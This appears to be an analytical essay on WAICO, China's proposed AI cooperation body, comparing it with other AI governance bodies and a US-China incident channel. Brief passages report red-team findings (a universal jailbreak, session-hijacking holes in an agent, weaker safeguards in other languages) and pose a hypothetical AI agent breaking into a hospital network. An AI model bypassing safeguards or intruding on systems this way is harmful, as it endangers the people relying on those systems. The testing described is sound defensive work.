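China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference, as reported in China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea that November. By June 2026 Beijing was stepping up preparations and inviting all governments to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The first 29 states signed on 16 July, less than a year after Li's speech. The IAEA's founders took nearly three years to agree on a statute after President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953, but they had to negotiate over inspections.

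Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos sent ministers or senior officials to sign, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Other founding members include Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Six of the eight signed through their embassies in China, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, and by November China was counting 38.

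China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The published one-sentence decision attaches no conditions. Later that month Russia's government accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026) reported. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect, so it seemed to be one short, and neither government announced that it was in force.

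A commentary in China's state-run Economic Daily (2026), whose title means roughly that action is what counts in global AI governance, praised China's ratification less than four months after the signing. That was quick, but ratifying is part of joining an organisation, and WAICO's members still have to act through it.

### What the members agreed to

In a 2026 blog post, Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the main articles. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions: matching members that need AI products with members that supply them, providing training, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging joint research and open-source development. WAICO is also to promote global AI governance in step with the UN's work and to cooperate with other international organisations.

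Most of these are jobs for a meeting place or a service provider. A government could coordinate its AI strategy with other members by sending an official to a workshop, without changing anything at home. Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, but the agreement as he describes it does not seem to give it that power. Governments that joined for training and cheaper technology would also have good reason to object to being bound by AI rules they had voted against.

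WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. All members sit in the Council, which meets in plenary once a year, makes the decisions and elects a chairperson, taking fair geographical distribution into account. Magliveras notes that the agreement does not detail the chairperson's powers, which the Council's rules of procedure will presumably settle. Lall's findings suggest that much will also depend on how independent the Secretariat is in practice, and therefore on whether the staff in Shanghai come from many countries or mostly from Chinese ministries.

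Magliveras's account mentions no inspectors, no panels or judges to decide complaints between members, and no duties for AI developers. The lack of a court is not unusual. The lack of any duty to report departures from common standards is more surprising, because Huang credits such a duty with much of the compliance in civil aviation, and it would have demanded little of members. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could later create a laboratory to test models, but the laboratory would see unpublished material only if governments and companies allowed it.

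The Council will set members' annual contributions using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The union has ten classes that pay different amounts, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also take account of a country's level of development and ability to pay. Suppose China paid 50 units and the other 37 signatories paid an average of 3. China's share would then be

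50 ÷ (50 + 37 × 3) ≈ 31 percent,

which is more than the United States pays at the IAEA.

WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals, other governments and international organisations, and can earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they must not distort WAICO's purposes. Lall treated non-government money as a sign of independence, but for WAICO it would be a bad sign if the money came from companies whose products it was recommending.

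Any state can apply to join WAICO, and the agreement sets no conditions beyond the Council's approval. The OECD's tax group, by contrast, made newcomers accept its minimum standards. Because a government can join WAICO without changing any law or practice, a company or foreign regulator can't tell from the membership list how well those countries oversee AI. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice, twice as long as at the WTO, and still has to pay what it owes.

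The three ratifications can come from any states, even those that develop little or no AI, whereas the treaty on pollution from ships also required a minimum share of tonnage. Magliveras thinks the low threshold should let WAICO start work early, but warns that its future will be in doubt if few other states follow.

### How few votes can carry a decision

The Council first tries to reach consensus. If every effort fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. A single government therefore can't block decisions the way India and the United States have been able to at the WTO. Magliveras mentions no special veto for China.

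Two-thirds of the 29 members is 19.3, so at least 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, two-thirds is 13.3, so a decision needs 14 votes.

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all members attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

In a large organisation, the minimum with everyone present voting comes to about

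⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9, or 44 percent of the membership.

Magliveras writes that 13 votes could carry a decision in an organisation of 29. He seems to have rounded the quorum down to 19 and then taken two-thirds of that, which is 12.7, or 13 votes. But a meeting of 19 would fall short of the quorum. For an organisation of three, he writes that a single vote in favour could carry a decision when two members attend. This is true only if the other member abstains, since international bodies usually treat an abstaining member as present but not voting. If both vote, one vote is only half, which is less than the two-thirds required.

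Abstentions lower the other figures too. If 26 of 38 members attend and eight abstain, 12 votes are enough to pass a decision, which is less than a third of the membership. Decisions with so little support would probably be rare, because members that strongly objected would attend and vote against them. When all 38 vote, 13 votes against are enough to defeat a proposal. Thirteen members could also block a decision by staying away, since only 25 would be left.

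The Council has to adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, and it could do so soon after the agreement takes effect. If only China, Russia and one other state had ratified by then, two of them could set the terms under which the other 35 signatories would later take their seats. Russia and the third state could in theory outvote China, but they are unlikely to try because China is the host and presumably the largest contributor. China could avoid the problem by waiting for more ratifications before the Council decides anything important.

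With no single-state veto, WAICO may find it fairly easy to pass decisions, but members may not have to follow them.

### Thirty-seven states and China

The 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's 193 members. Their share of AI development is harder to measure. By Epoch AI's figures, China has 15 percent of the world's AI supercomputing, and all countries other than China and the United States together have a tenth. WAICO's signatories would therefore have between 15 and 25 percent, with less than a tenth belonging to the 37 other than China. Their total is probably near the bottom of that range, because Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea are not among the known signatories.

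China is also the only known signatory with companies close to the frontier, such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Russia's Sber and Yandex train large models, but these are well behind. The United States (home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), Britain (Google DeepMind) and France (Mistral) are outside the organization.

WAICO covers much more of the development of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 ranked behind only two Claude models on one index of AI performance in August. People had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. A WAICO safety test for open-weight models would therefore involve the government of China, where both companies are based. Malaysia's signature may also matter more than the country's own AI industry suggests, because Malaysia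 hosts large data centres and Chinese companies rent some of their computing power abroad.

Chatham House also reports, citing a private conversation with a Chinese official, that Beijing plans to expand WAICO's membership greatly, mostly in the Global South. Fifty more members from that group might make WAICO more representative, but they would hardly change its coverage of frontier AI. They could increase its coverage of AI use, which matters more if WAICO's main work is to advise ministries on what to buy.

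Magliveras expects the European Union to stay out, if only because it already has its own AI Act. That is a weak reason, since Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed AI laws in late 2025 and still signed the agreement. A more likely reason is that European governments distrust an organisation that China proposed and hosts. Some of the countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment have instead joined Pax Silica, an American-led group.

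### Chinese promises and WAICO's own work

At the Shanghai conference, China promised AI cooperation centres with other regions and an AI-powered weather-warning system, in addition to the 5,000 training places. According to Chatham House, China is to provide the training through cooperation centres in groups it leads or has a key role in: ASEAN, the African Union, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

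If China keeps to that plan, many of the places could go to people whose governments have not joined WAICO. Most of the African Union's 55 members, for example, have not signed the agreement. China could have offered the same courses without WAICO. The weather system isn't an entirely new idea, because China's meteorological agency presented an AI warning system called MAZU at the Shanghai conference a year earlier.

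It is too soon to expect much from WAICO itself. Until the agreement takes effect, there is no Council to approve a budget or a programme, so any course that has already begun should be credited to its organiser rather than to WAICO. 曹 and 孙 reported that on 9 November China's foreign ministry was still talking about getting WAICO started, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

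The two kinds of work will be harder to separate once WAICO has a bank account. China could give it money for a course that a Chinese university teaches with Chinese models. WAICO would deserve credit for the course if its Council had chosen the subject and other members could have picked a different teacher. If China made those choices and WAICO only issued the certificates, the course would still be a Chinese programme. The officials who attended might find it just as useful, but it would give them little reason to defer to WAICO.

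### What different observers expect

Supporters see WAICO as a way to include countries that other AI bodies have left out. *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes it as China's response to calls from the Global South. The complaint about exclusion is serious because a health ministry in Tanzania, for example, may depend on an AI model without any say over how its developer tests it or when the developer withdraws it.

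A decision that poorer members proposed and that burdened China or a Chinese company would be better evidence that WAICO had given such a ministry a say than attendance figures or warm speeches, which would not show this. For example, poorer members might persuade the Council to require every supplier on WAICO's matching platform to publish safety tests in the languages of the countries where it sells. If Chinese suppliers complied, those members would have gained real influence.

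In CEIAS's collection of expert views, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO could make China's approach to AI, including state control of information, seem normal. Members could then promote that approach in more influential organisations, so WAICO would not have to replace them. Caster also notes that organisations shape accepted practice by training officials and setting technical standards. But Caster describes China's leadership in AI governance as more aspiration than impact so far, and it is too early to tell whether the warning about WAICO is correct.

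Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO attracts governments mainly because it might give them access to AI. She adds that American policy on foreign access to advanced models has changed so often that China can look like the more predictable partner. She also thinks that it may be a mistake to start by treating WAICO as a body that sets norms, and that Chinese norms may spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt than through documents.

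A WAICO standard copied from a Chinese one, or a matching platform with few suppliers from outside China, would support this reading. Wider use of Chinese models in member countries would not be enough evidence, because those models are cheap, anyone can download them, and they are spreading anyway. Researchers would have to compare use of the models in member countries and in similar countries that had not joined, as economists have done for the WTO, and check whether the gap widened after WAICO began work.

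China itself may also weaken this channel. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. If Beijing restricted downloads, governments that joined for the technology would have less reason to stay. Beijing could instead exempt WAICO's members, giving them access that outsiders lacked, but their cooperation would then reflect influence rather than authority because they would be cooperating to keep that access.

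Blablová's description of WAICO as a container for China's existing projects fits what is known of the promises better than the other readings do. BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation already bring many of the same governments together, and China plans to use them for the training. Blablová's view would gain support if WAICO's first annual report listed mainly existing Chinese courses under a new name. A project that Brazil and Kenya designed together through WAICO, without Chinese money or models, would count against it.

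Magliveras sees WAICO as a possible partner for the UN. He asks how the UN could leave WAICO out of its dialogue on AI governance if WAICO produced serious rules, and how the UN's scientific panel could ignore WAICO's work if the panel ever had to draft a legal instrument. Both conditions are highly uncertain, and Magliveras himself says that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. He also cites Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, for the suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions.

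Magliveras and Basu could both be right, because the same technical paper can inform UN officials and serve China's interests. Better evidence would be whether governments outside WAICO used the paper. If 38 members voted together for a Chinese text in the General Assembly, that would show China had organised a bloc. If the Indian or German government adopted a WAICO method for testing medical AI because its own experts found it sound, WAICO would have gained some authority of its own.

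Safety testing may be the best opportunity for this. Blablová cites studies that found the safeguards of some leading Chinese models easier to get around than those of comparable Western models. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging more rigorous testing. Some people Graylin met in Shanghai also wanted an international standard for safety evaluation. WAICO has no evident power to make a company submit a model, but China's government could tell its developers to cooperate. If Moonshot then delayed a release because WAICO's testers had found a fault, without an order from Beijing to do so, a frontier developer would have deferred to WAICO even though the United States had not joined.

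## What other AI bodies have produced and who uses it

Developers have already changed their products because government testers found faults in them. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer on its user's behalf. The holes could have let an attacker take control of the session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But CAISI is a national office, and it got access through a voluntary agreement with the company.

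Most governments now take part in at least one international body that deals with AI. These bodies publish a great deal, but only a few of their outputs have clearly affected a decision.

| Body | Who takes part | What it has produced | Who has used it in a decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | 15 founding members in 2020, 29 by 2024 | Expert reports and projects | Few known users | Merged with the OECD's AI work |
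| OECD's AI work | 44 countries at the time of the merger | Principles, a definition of AI, a reporting framework for companies | EU legislators | The definition became part of EU law |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, advised by a panel from about 30 countries | Reports in 2025 and 2026 | Advisers to California's governor | California passed a frontier AI law in 2025 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Joint tests of AI models | Mainly the institutes themselves | Members gave it a new name and a focus on measurement |
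| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | A preliminary report, a brief and a conference | No clear case yet | Second Dialogue due in May 2027 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | European and other signatories | A treaty and a method for assessing risks | No clear case yet | Needs five ratifications to take effect |
| Pax Silica | Seven founders, later 25 signatories | A declaration on supply chains | No clear case yet | Washington drafted a letter against rival initiatives |

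### A partnership that doubled its membership

Canada and France wanted an AI equivalent of the UN's climate science panel, and their project became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The United States stayed out at first but joined in 2020 as a founding member, partly to influence the project and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration also wanted a name that did not recall the climate panel, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). GPAI nearly doubled its membership in four years, adding Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Brookings calls this growth GPAI's most demonstrable success, although its founders wanted it to guide AI policy.

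Centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw all the substantive work, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control. To attract members, the founders had also let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. When the work turned out to need more money, governments found it hard to pay offices that belonged to another government, and staff often left.

GPAI's experts and member governments also disagreed about its purpose. The experts thought they had joined to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. Brookings blames this confusion for a lack of useful outputs. In July 2024 the OECD's secretary-general announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's own AI work.

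The disagreement over purpose probably did the most damage to GPAI. Brookings thinks any new body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That money would have paid for more reports, but several of the governments meant to use them had already decided not to take policy advice from GPAI. Brookings favours the OECD throughout, and GPAI's four years, which began during a pandemic, were a short trial. Even so, GPAI is a difficult case for both sides of the argument about membership, because it did not gain authority by starting as a small group of mostly rich democracies or by adding members later.

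### A definition that legislators copied

The OECD had produced guidance that governments could use, including its 2019 AI Principles, under which AI should be transparent, secure and respectful of human rights, among other things. Within weeks, the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. It is hard to find a decision that depended on the principles, though, because almost any government could say it already favoured trustworthy AI.

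The OECD's definition of an AI system had more effect. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The OECD revised it in November 2023, while the European Union was finishing its AI Act, and EU legislators put very similar wording into the Act. Because the Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules a programmer wrote, a company that sells software in Europe now has to determine whether its product infers its outputs.

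The OECD's definition of an AI system spread for some of the same reasons as the Basel Committee's capital ratio. It was short and already available when legislators needed one, and using it made European law easier to reconcile with rules elsewhere. But companies pay attention to the definition because the EU can fine them, which the OECD cannot do.

The OECD's reporting framework for companies has less influence. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima Process. The OECD then wrote a questionnaire on how companies follow the code, including how they identify risks, test models, protect them from theft and handle incidents. About twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published answers by the spring of 2025.

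Anyone can compare the answers, and a company that describes a safety test in public may find it embarrassing to drop the test later. However, the OECD does not check or grade the answers. The framework resembles civil aviation's duty to report departures from standards, except that companies can decline to take part. They could come under more pressure to report if a government refused to buy from companies that had not, or if an insurer charged those companies more.

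### Two scientific assessments

Governments at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 commissioned a scientific review of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each with about a hundred contributors. The reports review the evidence on what general-purpose models can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, but make no policy recommendations.

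One traceable use of the first International AI Safety Report was in California. Advisers whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for guidance on frontier AI cited it in their own report of June 2025, and legislators drew on the advisers' work for a law passed that September. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The International AI Safety Report was one of many sources, and legislators had been trying to regulate frontier AI before it came out. It probably made the case for the law easier to defend more than it changed anyone's mind.

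The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does similar work with a much broader mandate from governments. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva.

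The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Its *Preliminary Report* page also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Many AI researchers had made both points before. A government that distrusts reports from London or San Francisco may give them more weight when they come from a panel with members from every UN region, but no government has yet clearly changed a policy because of the report.

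At the UN's climate panel, which inspired much of this work, government delegates approve the summary of each main report line by line. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence will find it harder to dismiss later. Neither AI assessment has this step. Experts decide the final text, which makes the assessments faster but leaves governments freer to ignore them. The United States did not endorse the second International AI Safety Report, although its experts had helped with the first.

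António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He used the meeting to announce a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI, a network for building countries' AI skills and an initiative on AI's environmental effects, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* by Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026). Hickok and colleagues see growing international agreement on an approach based on human rights, but attendance is weak evidence of that. The announcements were Guterres's own initiatives, and his successor will have to turn them into working programmes.

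### Joint tests and the institutes behind them

Ten AI safety institutes and similar offices formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. They came from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members tested models together to see whether laboratories in different countries would get the same results.

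One exercise in 2025, led by Singapore, covered ten languages. Testers translated harmful requests from English, put them to two openly available models and compared how often the models refused. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in the other languages. The testers also could not rely on a second AI model to grade the answers, because it sometimes missed problems that native speakers noticed. Another exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of private data and hacking. Scores could depend on how testers set up a model, such as how many attempts they allowed it.

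These findings are modest, but a standard test has to deal with such details. A regulator in Nairobi can't rely on a score from Seoul without knowing how many attempts the model had. According to allAfrica, the UN's panel also recommended in a November 2026 brief that countries test AI in their own languages. Models can still be less safe in some languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, so the network's early work seems to have addressed the right problem.

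Two of the network's members had the clearest effects on developers, by working directly with companies. Besides the ChatGPT Agent case, OpenAI said Britain's AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of the reports led to engineering changes. Anthropic said it redesigned part of its safeguards after British and American testers found a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that bypassed the safeguards on many subjects.

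This is authority, since the institutes had no power to order a repair. But deferring was easy for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had invited the tests and wanted to find such weaknesses before criminals did. It would be much stronger evidence of authority if a company postponed a profitable release on a tester's advice.

Each institute's place in its own government also affects the network. Trump appointees removed "safety" from the American institute's name in 2025, a few months after Britain had changed "safety" to "security" in the name of its own. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the technical work well and probably made it easier for American officials to stay in the network. Members, including Kenya and South Korea, can still compare methods, but they have not promised to act on what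 they find.

### A treaty and a supply-chain club

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states and separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Britain, the EU and the United States signed it on the day it opened, 5 September 2024, and other countries outside Europe, such as Canada and Japan, signed later. Parties must make sure AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its use, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights.

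The negotiators secured this wide participation by granting exemptions. The treaty binds public authorities and companies that act for them. For other companies, each government may either apply the treaty's obligations or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures". Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. Many of the exemptions suited the United States. Nearly every negotiation it joins involves a trade-off between how many countries take part and how much the agreement requires of them.

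The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. News accounts disagree about how many have ratified it. The Council's treaty office in Strasbourg keeps the official count, which does not include signatures. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of the parties will review how governments carry it out, but the treaty will have no court of its own.

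Pax Silica requires less of its members and can offer them more. The United States founded it in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea to secure supplies of the minerals, chips and equipment that AI depends on. Its non-binding declaration had 25 signatories about a month after WAICO's founding, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. About 35 other countries signed a broader American statement on AI's opportunities in June 2026.

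Pax Silica has few founders, but they are important to AI. South Korean companies, for example, make much of the memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply materials and machines to chip factories. In principle, these governments could make access depend on a safety standard, as the regulators of New York and London did with a standard for banking. But they set up Pax Silica to protect supply, and it has no safety standard to enforce.

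American officials have also considered using Pax Silica to discourage countries from joining other groups. The State Department drafted a letter warning signatories of the June statement against "duplicative initiatives", though it named neither China nor WAICO. The letter had not been sent when The Next Web reported on it. Countries can belong to both groups, and many would rather have American chips and Chinese training than choose between them. If Washington forced the choice, governments that joined Pax Silica would mainly be showing how much they needed the chips.

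In November 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, five weeks before he was due to leave office, Guterres called for an AI risk management framework at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, organised by the UN and the Barbadian government. He wanted common safety measures and tests, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not carry these out alone.

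He gave two versions of the request that day. The Express Tribune quotes him asking governments to develop the framework "within the next year", backed by independent oversight. allAfrica quotes him asking them to "begin discussions" on one. A year is a plausible deadline for starting talks but, judging by the talks on the IAEA's statute, would be very fast for finishing them.

The summit's Call to Action made an easier request, urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Such a pool would be useful to a university in Bridgetown, for example, regardless of what happened to the framework.

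Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, suggested a more direct way for a small state to get a frontier developer to listen. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" for a company's models in an emergency, she said the power to cut them off had to be a condition of the sale. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

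Both proposals would give companies a reason to comply that the UN framework lacks. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could give up sales there without much loss. Mottley's condition would work far better if the whole Caribbean or the EU wrote the same clause into its contracts. A UN body could usefully draft such a clause even if it never gained the power to enforce it.

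Guterres argued that only the UN, where the whole world is represented, has the legitimacy to lead. He also conceded that power was moving from governments to a few companies and people, and that the institutions founded after the Second World War were not equipped for this. AFP's reporter wrote in The Express Tribune that international regulation looked like "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China competed for the lead.

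### An alert channel between two governments

On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a much narrower arrangement to Chinese officials in New York, under which each government would alert the other to serious AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Omitting the most contentious subject probably made a quick agreement possible, and it avoided the kind of linkage between issues that has held up deals at the WTO.

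After a summit in Washington between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments had agreed by 26 September to set up the channel and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differed in wording. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, and expected the next talks "by November", while the Chinese text used "AI" and "in November".

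In a 10 November speech, Bessent said the United States and China also expected to compare how they review advanced models before release and how they keep people responsible for overseeing them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). At the time, Chinese ministries were proposing export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly because of the risk that AI could escape control. Both governments therefore had some interest in the subject beyond diplomacy.

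A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what the officials had to settle: which incidents count as major, how soon a government must report one, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not.

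Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network on a Friday night. The company may need until Sunday to be sure that the agent was its own. If only confirmed incidents must be reported, the Chinese government will hear on Sunday at the earliest, and by then it may have concluded that the American government was behind the attack. If suspected incidents must be reported too, the American government has to admit a possible fault before it knows the facts, and may give Chinese intelligence a description of a weakness that other systems share. Officials will be tempted to report late under either rule, so the agreed deadline matters more than the promise to be open.

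Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump repeated that he opposed global rules that could stifle the technology, and the Chinese account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 24 November the dialogue was still scheduled for that month. That day, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

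With only two members, the channel would cover about 90 percent of the world's AI supercomputing, according to Epoch AI's figures for 2025. No other arrangement with so few members covers nearly as much. The channel would still leave out everyone else an incident could harm, including the Barbadian bank that Mottley's interviewer asked about, unless the two governments chose to pass on their warnings.

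### One central body or many specialised ones

Brookings argues for building on existing institutions. It describes AI governance as a "regime complex", political scientists' term for a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Small groups can move quickly, and larger ones can take up their work later. For example, G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017 led to the OECD's principles, and the G20 then based its own on those. If one institution stalls or a powerful member captures it, the others can carry on. Brookings therefore advises the UN to bring the groups together and to resist creating a new organisation.

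The comparison gives this view some support. Legislators copied a definition from the OECD and developers fixed problems that national testers found, while the universal forum has so far produced a report, a conference and several announcements. But the UN panel and Dialogue are barely a year old, and in 2020 it would have been too early to judge the OECD's AI work fairly. The small groups' record is also less impressive than it looks. GPAI was small, but governments used little of what it produced, and the best results with developers came from two institutes in the countries where the leading companies are based.

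Part of the case for one central body is that countries with few AI specialists can't take part in many bodies at once. A ministry with three specialists can't send them to meetings in Geneva, Paris, Shanghai and Strasbourg and still do its work at home. Large countries can, so a system of many bodies favours them even if every body is open to all countries. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Mottley similarly complained in Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them.

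Powerful states can also move a subject to whichever forum suits them. In the 1980s, developing countries had the votes to block rich countries at the UN agency for intellectual property, so rich countries took the subject to the GATT. Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could discourage such moves. They add that a choice of forums sometimes helps, because it lets governments bypass one that has stopped working. WTO members did this when they set up their own appeals arrangement.

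Duplication has a cost for testing too. If each pair of countries had to negotiate recognition of each other's tests, then n countries would need

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

agreements. The network's ten founding members would need 45, and all 193 UN members would need 18,528. With one common test, each country has to adopt it only once. This is a good argument for a common standard, but a common standard does not require a central organisation. The OECD's definition became common because others copied it.

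Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central body would be brittle, because its founding treaty could lock in what governments believed about AI when they signed it. The collapse of the WTO's appeals court lends weight to this worry. They conclude that design details matter more than whether there is one body or many, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than none.

The existing range of separate bodies seems good enough for most of the work. Different groups can write definitions, run tests and assess the science without interfering with one another, and a poor product from one does limited harm. Incident reports are the main exception, because a government that receives a warning needs to know immediately what the sender means by "serious". The OECD has already published a definition of an AI incident. American and Chinese officials could save months by starting from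 it, although China does not belong to the OECD and may prefer wording it helped write.
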